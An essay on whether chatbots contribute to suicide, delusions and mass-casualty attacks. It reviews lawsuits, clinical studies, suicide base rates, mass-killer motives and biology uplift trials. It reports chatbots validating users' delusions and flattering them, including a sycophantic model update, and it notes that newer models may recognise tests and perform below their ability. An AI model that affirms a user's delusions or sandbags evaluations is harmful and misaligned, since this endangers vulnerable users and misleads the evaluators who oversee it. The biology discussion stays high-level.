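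The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* describes one of these missions in more detail. According to the complaint, Gavalas drove for more than 90 minutes to a storage facility near Miami's airport, carrying knives and tactical gear, to intercept a truck and destroy it along with any witnesses, but no truck came. At another point he asked Gemini whether they were taking part in a very realistic role-playing game, and it allegedly treated the question as a psychological symptom. This may be the most important allegation in the case, because he seems to have been checking whether his beliefs were true, and a friend would probably have told him the truth.

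Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. As with OpenAI's similar defence in the Raine case, both this and the allegations could be true.

Complete logs from cases like these show what a chatbot wrote, but not how the same person would have fared without it. The press also selects the most dramatic cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news coverage, warns that descriptions of users as dependent on a chatbot often come from relatives or journalists rather than from clinical measurement.

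Doctors' case reports have a similar problem, though doctors can at least examine the patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but it classifies the episode as substance-induced. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports on a 19-year-old who came to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. By then he already believed that online media were sending him coded messages, and doctors had diagnosed psychosis, so the chatbot did not start his illness, though it may well have made his treatment harder.

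### What patient records and surveys show

"AI psychosis" is the popular name for delusions that appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses "AI delusions" instead, because a person can have a delusion without having a psychotic illness.

Two research groups have looked for such cases in hospital records. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They then read the notes of the matching patients who had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Chatbot use had apparently made psychosis worse in 28 patients, or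 about one in 7,700 of all those whose notes were searched.

The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients. They classed only three as having new symptoms after being previously healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among patients whose chatbot use was harmless. However, 25 had taken psychiatric medication at some time. Most likely, chatbots mainly affect people who are already becoming ill, and the early stage of illness is especially dangerous.

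Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model with a documented tendency to flatter. That is a disproportionate share, since the period after the release covers only a little over half of the study. But ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, and doctors who had read about AI psychosis in the news were more likely to ask about it. The researchers say their design cannot establish causation.

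The Vanderbilt team adds that its rate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures on psychosis and mania. This seems doubtful, because OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause, while the Vanderbilt team counted psychiatric patients over more than three years whose symptoms a chatbot seemed to have worsened. Whether the two numbers are close is therefore not evidence for or against either.

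*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a Danish study that used a similar method. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings in more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They found 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots. For 38 of these, the notes suggested possible harm, including worse delusions in eleven cases and suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. Some of those six had only asked the chatbot about ways of injuring themselves.

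The same notes showed 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or relieving loneliness. Neither this count nor the count of harmful cases measures how common such use is, because Danish doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots. Østergaard thinks there are many more harmful cases, and Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of notes describing possible harm rose over time. But helpful use may be undercounted too, since patients have, if anything, less reason to tell a psychiatrist about a chatbot that helps them.

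*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 users' accounts of mental health harm linked to chatbots. Researchers judged that 102 involved delusions, most often the belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the account showed the chatbot validating the belief. The other 52 contained no clear sign of validation, the central step in the proposed mechanism, though brief accounts may have left it out. People submitted these accounts because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause harm.

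Surveys of the general population avoid that bias but introduce another. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, based on 20,847 people, found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Among the young Americans in the smaller survey, those who had recently used chatbots for emotional support had 2.29 times the odds of significant depressive symptoms. People who feel well rarely look for emotional support, so we would expect this association even if chatbots did no harm.

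There is some evidence that distress comes before dependence on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence. This doesn't rule out an effect in the other direction. A depressed teenager might turn to a chatbot for comfort and become more depressed because of it.

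The same review contains the most alarming survey result: in a sample of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. To these teenagers, "encouraged" could mean anything from an explicit suggestion to a gloomy story they had asked for, and a survey doesn't show the conversations themselves. But if even a tenth of these teenagers meant it literally, the problem would be far more common than the known cases and lawsuits suggest.

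### Do chatbots also help?

Randomised trials separate cause from effect better, because they assign people to the chatbot at random. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 17 comparisons in adolescents and young adults. Chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as a small to moderate effect. The results varied widely across the comparisons.

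Most of that evidence is not about products like ChatGPT. The clearest benefits came from chatbots that choose their replies from a prepared set or follow fixed rules. These chatbots can't make up new replies that build on a user's delusion. For generative chatbots, which compose new text as ChatGPT does, the estimated effect was large but too uncertain to be statistically significant.

Trials also tend to have supervision that ordinary users lack. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports a pilot with no serious adverse events, but its software flagged any mention of self-harm to a human, and therapists could monitor the conversations. The paper also mentions a trial with hospital patients that went smoothly after excluding those at high risk, such as people who were actively psychotic. These results make it plausible that a carefully designed chatbot can help many people,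 but they don't tell us much about what happens when a suicidal person uses a general-purpose chatbot alone.

The effect on that person also depends on what other support they have. Someone with a good therapist and close friends may lose something by turning to a chatbot instead, but someone with neither may have had nobody to tell. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a growing gap between the demand for mental health services and the number of people who can provide them. If chatbots mostly reach people who would otherwise go without care, even mediocre support could prevent some deaths.

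Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that the real-world effect of chatbots on young people's suicide risk remains unknown. They work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human help by text message, and they call for studies that follow young users over time. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) plans a similar study with Stanford that will compare psychiatric patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

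### How many suicides would there be anyway?

More than 720,000 people die by suicide every year, or roughly 8.8 per 100,000 of the world's approximately 8.2 billion people. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, so suppose that 1.2 billion people use chatbots. At the global average rate, about 105,000 of them would die by suicide every year, or 2,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

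This is a rough figure. Small children rarely use chatbots and very rarely die by suicide, so the rate among users could be higher than the world average. Rates also differ between countries, and people in distress may be more likely to use chatbots. But no reasonable adjustment would make the figure small.

Many of these people would leave behind conversations about their problems. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users had turned to language models for mental health. If those rates held among these 105,000 people, between 25,000 and 51,000 a year would have discussed their mental health with a chatbot before dying by suicide. Investigators could therefore find thousands of disturbing chat histories even if chatbots were harmless or saved lives on balance.

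Case counts therefore cannot show that chatbots cause suicide. Lawsuit counts are no better, since lawyers decide when and how to file. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general announced on one day in October 2026. The suits had the same counsel and shared long identical passages.

At the average suicide rate, about 1,350 of 800 million users would die by suicide each week, while OpenAI's estimate implies that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if everyone who died was in that group, only about one in 900 of its members would die in a given week. That risk is far higher than the general population's, but too low for a company to identify the people who are about to die just by looking for suicidal conversations.

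However, the same numbers are also a reason not to dismiss the danger. If chatbots raised or lowered the suicide rate among their users by 1%, about 1,000 more or fewer people would die every year. A 10% change would mean roughly 10,000 more or fewer deaths a year, many times the number killed in all the known attacks in which the attacker used a chatbot.

An effect of that size could go undetected. A conventional one-year trial would need about 1.8 billion people in each group, more than the number of users in this example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% change in suicides. Detecting a 10% change would take about 19 million in each group. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or neither. Trials of that size can measure mood, but at the average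 suicide rate, 185 people would have about one suicide every 60 years. National statistics cover enough people, but suicide rates also change with the economy, the age of the population and other factors, so it would be hard to tell how much of a small rise was due to chatbots.

Researchers could learn more by studying people at high risk, among whom deaths and attempts are more frequent, or by comparing users before and after a model changes. AI companies have the user data for the second kind of study, but they would need to link it to health records, which raises serious privacy problems. They may also be reluctant to investigate.

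A net effect also hides how many people were harmed and how many were helped. A chatbot that led to 5,000 suicides and prevented 6,000 would have saved 1,000 lives on balance. That would be a good reason not to ban it, but it would not excuse the 5,000 deaths if a better design could have avoided them.

### Could one cause affect many people at once?

Suicides are not entirely independent of each other. The best evidence comes from research on suicide contagion, in which news of one death leads to others. A 2020 review in the BMJ by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. General reporting on suicide had no clear effect. David Fink and colleagues (2018) counted about 1,840 more US suicides than expected in the five months after the actor Robin Williams died by suicide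 in August 2014, an increase of nearly 10%.

So an influence that is harmless to nearly everyone can cause many deaths when it reaches a whole country. The people whose deaths followed Williams's did not know each other or act together, and only statistics revealed the connection. Chatbots might work in a similar way. In some respects they have more potential for harm, because a chatbot can spend months responding to one person's particular reasons for despair. But a news story about a famous death gives everyone the same example to imitate at the same time, while chatbot conversations are private and differ from one another.

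Those conversations all use the same model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Its routine tests looked good, although some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release, following many public complaints.

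ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. No therapist, newspaper or cult leader has ever been able to change how they speak to so many people over a weekend. Nobody has shown that the update caused any deaths. At the average rate, about 480 people in a group of 500 million die by suicide in four days. If the update had raised that rate by as much as 10%, about 48 more people would have died, too few for any statistical agency to notice. Over a year, the same increase would have meant about 4,400 more deaths.

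This suggests that an obvious fault is less dangerous than a subtle one. Users noticed the April update because it was absurdly flattering, and OpenAI could correct it everywhere within days because it controls the model centrally. A model that was slightly too agreeable with people in despair might stay in use for a year. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update came out, so if ChatGPT's sycophancy contributed to his death, the fault was already in the earlier version.

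A single mass suicide would be quite different. On 18 November 1978, Jim Jones, the leader of an American religious movement called the Peoples Temple, told his followers to kill themselves, and 909 people died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. Adults killed about 300 children, and armed guards surrounded the others, so many of the deaths were murders. Jones had brought his followers to a remote jungle, controlled what they heard from outside and made them rehearse their deaths. On the last day they were all in one place, under pressure from him and from one another.

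None of the cases above is comparable. The patients in the Vanderbilt and Danish studies became ill separately, and the deadliest of the Raine, Soelberg and Gavalas cases involved two deaths in one household. A chatbot can isolate a user to some extent, as the lawsuits allege, but it can't post guards, and most users still meet people every day who might notice that something is wrong. To cause self-harm on a mass scale, it would also have to lead many people to the same decision at the same time, and some of them would hesitate, tell a relative or share screenshots.

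The cases are most alike in the content of the delusions. In the 185 user reports, 47 of the 102 people with delusions believed that the AI was conscious, and Gavalas allegedly came to believe the same about Gemini. Similar models seem to lead unconnected people to similar beliefs, but these people did not form a group or follow a common plan. The danger would be greater if many followers gathered around one AI character that remembered them all and put them in touch with each other, especially if a human leader controlled what it told them. That would look much more like a cult than like today's private conversations, and outsiders would be more likely to notice it.

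## How many people want to kill on a large scale, and what has stopped them?

An attack requires motive, ability and opportunity at the same time. Many people who want others dead never act because they lack ability or opportunity. AI that teaches or plans matters most for those who lack only ability.

Shooting people takes little ability. Among American mass shooters whose guns researchers could trace, 77% had bought at least some of them legally, according to *Public Mass Shootings* (2022), a summary from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm. A chatbot could probably have added little to their ability. Killing thousands of people is much harder, and a lack of ability may be the main reason it happens so rarely.

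### What the records of mass shooters show

The Violence Project's *Research Database* lists 202 public mass shootings in the United States from 1966 to 2025 that each killed at least four people. These attacks killed 1,446 people, an average of about seven per attack. The typical attack kills fewer. Among the 25 most recent cases, the median death toll was five, although the gunman in Uvalde, Texas, killed 21.

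Those 25 attacks took place over a little more than four years, or about six a year in a country of 340 million. Fewer than one American in 50 million therefore commits such a crime in a given year. More people must want to, because the database leaves out foiled plots, attacks with other weapons and gunmen who killed fewer than four people.

Many of the attackers were suicidal. The National Institute of Justice, using the same database up to 2019, found that 30% of shooters were suicidal before the attack and a further 39% during it. A doctor or relative could have noticed only the first group in time to help prevent the attack. The Violence Project's website gives 69% for "prior suicidality", which seems to combine the two groups. Among school pupils who carried out mass shootings, 92% were suicidal before or during the attack.

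Political attackers may be different. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, cites a study of far-right and jihadist violence in the United States that found suicide attackers were no more likely than other attackers to have attempted suicide before.

An attacker who expects to die is hard to deter, because prison is no threat to them. Of the shooters in the National Institute of Justice's figures, 38.4% killed themselves at the scene and police killed another 20.3%. James Densley, a co-founder of the Violence Project, told WhoWhatWhy's *Inside the Mind of the American Mass Shooter* that the attackers intend the shooting as their "final act" and have no real getaway plan. Planning is also easier for someone who doesn't need to escape.

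The two main defences left are making the attack difficult and finding the person beforehand. The second has some promise because nearly half of the shooters had told somebody about their plans, and people in a suicidal crisis often recover if they get help. The threat of punishment may still deter some people, since about four in ten shooters did not die at the scene.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had the motive for mass killing and far more resources than any lone gunman. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, believed that the group had to bring on the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) recounts that the group turned to violence after Asahara failed to win a seat in parliament. It tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. It had thousands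 of members, a large fortune, its own laboratories and several followers with scientific training.

The biological programme failed. Members released what they believed were deadly agents several times in the early 1990s, with no known deaths. The group's chemists succeeded in making sarin, a nerve agent, which members used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995 members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. These attacks fell far short of the group's aim of starting a war to end the world.

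Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, traced much of the failure to the way Aum worked. Asahara could order a weapons programme and pay for it without asking anyone, but the same hierarchy distorted his followers' judgement of how the work was going. Only trusted insiders could take part, which kept out better-qualified people. Spreading an agent was also a separate problem from making one. The subway attack was rushed because the leaders expected a police raid, and it used an impure product and crude equipment.

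Aum hid its work poorly. Its laboratories had accidents and its neighbours complained about smells, but the police were slow to act, partly because they were wary of interfering with a religion.

An AI system might have helped Aum by catching technical mistakes that its laboratory staff missed. It would probably have helped less with most followers' unwillingness to contradict their leader, or with the group's rush to act before the police came.

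### Germanwings

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the 27-year-old co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked him out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board, including himself. In a few minutes he killed more than ten times as many people as Aum killed in its subway attack after years of work.

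Lubitz had interrupted his training in 2008 because of severe depression. French investigators found that he had become ill again by the end of 2014 and had seen several doctors, one of whom recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. He hid this from his employer, and none of the doctors told the aviation authorities. The investigators thought he was probably afraid of losing his right to fly.

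He needed nothing a chatbot could have taught him, because the airline had already trained him and given him the controls. Even the locked cockpit door was a safety measure, which airlines had strengthened after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Within days, European regulators tried to reduce the opportunity for such an act by recommending that at least two people stay in the cockpit at all times, although they later relaxed this advice.

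### Do motive and skill rarely coincide?

Learning to make a weapon that kills thousands usually takes years of training, among teachers and colleagues who might notice a change in someone's behavior, and those who finish have careers to lose. People who want to kill on that scale are often unable to complete such training. More than 80% of the shooters in National Institute of Justice data were in crisis before they attacked.

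The 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado shows how a lack of skill can limit a death toll. The two attackers planted home-made bombs that might have killed 488 students in the cafeteria, according to *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016). The bombs failed, and the pair killed 13 people.

A rough calculation shows how much protection this separation could give. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that about 30,000 people in 2022 had the skills to follow even basic instructions for assembling a virus. If they committed mass murder at the same rate as Americans commit mass shootings, there would be one attack about every 1,900 years. If a tool gave the same ability to 30 million people, there would be one about every two years.

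The main argument for worrying about AI that supplies skill is that few people have had both the desire to kill on a large scale and the skill to do it, and AI makes the skilled group much larger. The danger would therefore grow even if nobody became more violent. As Grey and Segerie put it, one motivated person with AI assistance might do what used to take teams of experts.

The calculation could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high, because about 70% of mass shooters knew at least some of their victims, and a man who wants revenge on his former workplace doesn't necessarily want an epidemic. It may also be too low, because the same method underestimates how often pilots crash planes deliberately. For the world's roughly 300,000 airline pilots, it predicts one deliberate crash about every 190 years, but investigators have attributed at least two to pilots in the past 50 years,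 the Germanwings crash and one in Namibia in 2013 that killed 33 people. People who already have a deadly tool may need to want to use it only briefly, whereas someone who has to learn first has time to change their mind.

Some skilled people also have a motive. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died by suicide before he could stand trial, and a scientific panel later said the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the case.

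Another obstacle is the need for accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private system of belief. But at present an individual would find this much harder than a group would, and the members of a group normally have to share the motive. Few ideologies could persuade several capable people to help destroy the world. If AI could do the accomplices' work, a would-be killer would no longer have to recruit them or risk one of them going to the police.

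A good objection to all this is that mass killers tend to lack patience, judgment and secrecy as well as skill, and a chatbot that explains a technique doesn't give them the self-control to practise it for months. The Violence Project found evidence of significant planning in only 31% of cases, and 47% of the attackers had told someone about their plans. Aum had patience and money, but poor judgment still hindered it.

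The averages are only partly reassuring, though. Nearly a third of the attackers planned carefully, and that may be an underestimate, because the researchers relied on public sources and would have missed any planning that nobody reported. About half told no one, as far as is known. The danger comes from the most disciplined few, and we can learn little about them from the typical attacker. AI might also make up for some of these weaknesses, for example by breaking a long task into smaller steps or pointing out a bad decision. But an impatient person can still give up, even with AI's help, so these traits would probably still prevent many attacks after lack of skill no longer did.

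### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known general version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, and humanity has no way to uninvent a technology.

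He illustrates this with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have tried to ban nuclear physics, but other scientists would have made the same discovery, and governments could not have removed all the glass and metal. Sooner or later one person after another would have used such a bomb, until people abandoned the cities.

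Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone opposes, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and actors have a wide range of motives. A small number of these actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

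The more damage a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still leave the world vulnerable. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. The world could survive many such attacks, and most cities would probably be spared. If they could instead make a disease that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. This difference is why discussion of AI misuse focuses mostly on biology.

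Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing that individuals and small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computers.

Data on American mass shootings provide a partial answer to Hanson's challenge. Sixteen of the 20 deadliest between 1966 and 2019 took place in the last 20 years of that period. But better technology may explain little of this, since shooters also imitate one another and choose crowded places. CeSIA describes a much steeper trend, from about five victims for a person with a rock to 250,000 for a person with a nuclear weapon in 1945. That comparison is misleading, because building the bomb took an enormous government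 project and dropping it took a military operation. Hanson's challenge therefore remains unanswered for the largest kinds of harm, although past data would give no warning of a sudden discovery of the kind Bostrom describes.

### Who would destroy the world if they could?

Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, objects that researchers have examined dangerous technologies closely but lumped together the people who might use them as "terrorists" or "psychopaths". *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) compares a world of peaceful people who all have access to doomsday weapons with a world of psychopaths who have only one such weapon, and the first is safer even though it has more weapons.

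Most violent people would not want to use a doomsday weapon. To cause human extinction deliberately, a person must want everyone else to die and accept dying too. That excludes nearly all states and political terrorists, who want to rule a territory or free a people and need survivors to do it. Torres identifies several types of people who remain. Some religious extremists believe the world must be destroyed to be saved, and some radical environmentalists want the human species gone. A few philosophers' arguments imply that ending all life would be right because it would end all suffering. The last type is people with private grievances, such as school shooters. Torres thinks the Columbine attackers would have pressed a doomsday button, which is plausible but impossible to check.

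Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates people who want human extinction from those who want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation or start an apocalyptic war. Aum belongs in the second group. The group of people who might be willing to kill thousands is wider, because it includes anyone who would accept a massacre for an ordinary political aim.

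Nobody knows how many people belong to any of these groups. Crime databases record people who acted, and someone who wanted to kill millions but lacked the means usually leaves no trace. There are almost certainly some such people among eight billion, but there could be ten or 100,000. A survey wouldn't tell us, because the few respondents who tick absurd answers for fun would probably far outnumber the sincere ones.

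### How the numbers multiply

A simple formula shows what depends on what:

disasters per year = willing people × share who try each year × share of attempts that succeed

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world would be willing to cause a "disaster", meaning an attack that kills thousands, and that 1% of them try in a given year, which makes ten attempts. To succeed, an attacker needs enough skill, which one in 1,000 has, and enough patience, judgment and secrecy, which one in ten has. If these traits are independent, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

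| Assumption | Willing people | Share who try each year | Share who succeed | Average gap between disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years |
| AI makes adequate skill 100 times as common | 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 10 years |
| The same, and twice as many try | 1,000 | 2% | 1 in 100 | 5 years |
| AI gives every attacker the skill, but only 1 in 1,000 has the other traits | 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 years |

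AI could most directly change the share who succeed. It could also raise the share who try, since people seldom attempt what they think is hopeless. It might also increase the number of willing people if chatbots reinforce violent ideas, as they may have done in some of the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Safeguards and police work reduce these same numbers.

The last row of the table quantifies the objection about patience and secrecy. Even a perfect tutor cannot raise the success rate above the share of attackers who have the other traits. Assuming that skill and patience are independent may also somewhat overstate the danger from AI, because people who have finished years of training are probably more patient than people who want a shortcut.

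Since the number of willing people could be ten or 100,000, the formula cannot predict how often disasters will happen. In the second row, ten willing people would mean one disaster every 1,000 years, and 100,000 would mean ten a year. Recent history makes the highest figures hard to believe for the world before AI, but it can't rule out most of the others. The effect of a change is easier to estimate. If AI made success 100 times as likely and nothing else changed, there would be 100 times as many disasters, however many willing people there are. Trials of how much AI helps people with biology are therefore useful even though nobody can count the people who would misuse that help.

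## How much can today's AI add to an attacker's ability to kill thousands?

Most research on how much skill AI could give an attacker is about biology. In the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI did no better overall than beginners with only the internet. But that trial used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has since said that one of its newer models could significantly help attackers with plenty of resources.

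### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a knowledge test, in which researchers give a model questions that specialists find hard and compare its answers with theirs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology problems, while experts score about 22%. These tests measure what a model knows, but not whether a beginner can ask it the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and then do the work by hand.

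In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published an early red-team exercise by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in which small teams played the part of attackers and spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had the internet alone. Specialists scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. OpenAI published a similar study the same month, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance.

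These two studies are now mostly of historical interest. Models have improved a great deal since then, and some of RAND's participants struggled because the models refused to answer them. Anthropic later gave people up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that those who used Claude 4 models with the usual protections removed scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those with only the internet. An earlier Anthropic experiment, in 2024, tested basic laboratory procedures and found no evidence that Claude helped.

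A plan that looks good on paper can still fail because its author lacks practical skill, can't get the materials or gives up. The graders can only judge the text, since nobody can try the plan out. Outsiders also have to take the results largely on trust. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that only Anthropic currently runs such trials with experts, and that the trials are not standardised and nobody else can replicate them. Newer models sometimes recognise a test and may then perform below their real ability.

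Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether AI makes the difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

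An attack requires physical work as well as solving problems at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. To measure how much it helps with physical work, researchers have to test beginners in a laboratory.

### What beginners managed in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people in Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The tasks used harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous.

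Participants were randomly assigned to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

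The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, but it is also far from the large benefit many had expected. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it.

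The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from those models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

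The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, AI may have had no effect, or even made success less likely. It seems unlikely that AI made success more than 2.6 times as likely for these users and models.

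Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was on one basic skill, which 68.8% of the AI group mastered, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also mastered it about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and keep going more than it helped them finish.

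Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument and what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more did no better on the basic skill than those who used it less.

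The trial's tasks were also easier than an attacker's would be. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project, hide what they were doing or spread anything. However, about one beginner in 15 completed the core tasks in two months with only the internet and no teacher. Though low, this rate suggests that lack of training was never an absolute barrier, even before AI.

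The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and has an interest in its result. But the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, and they report that the funders had no authority over the design.

### Would the 2026 models help more?

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The best available substitute is a re-examination of the first trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks.

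The reanalysis focused on an early step done entirely at a computer, where a chatbot ought to be most useful. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but many of them had asked for correct and incorrect materials together and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those completed the task. Their success rate was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count, which had made a lack of manual skill look like the problem.

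So bad advice may explain part of the disappointing result, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also handle vague or badly worded questions better, which matters for beginners. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but they tested models on old questions and did not test new participants in a laboratory. Some participants who went wrong early might have failed later even with better advice.

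How much more uplift AI could provide depends on the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing a job and find hard to put into words. Many experts have treated it as a natural defence against biological attacks, but *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on would-be attackers being inexperienced.

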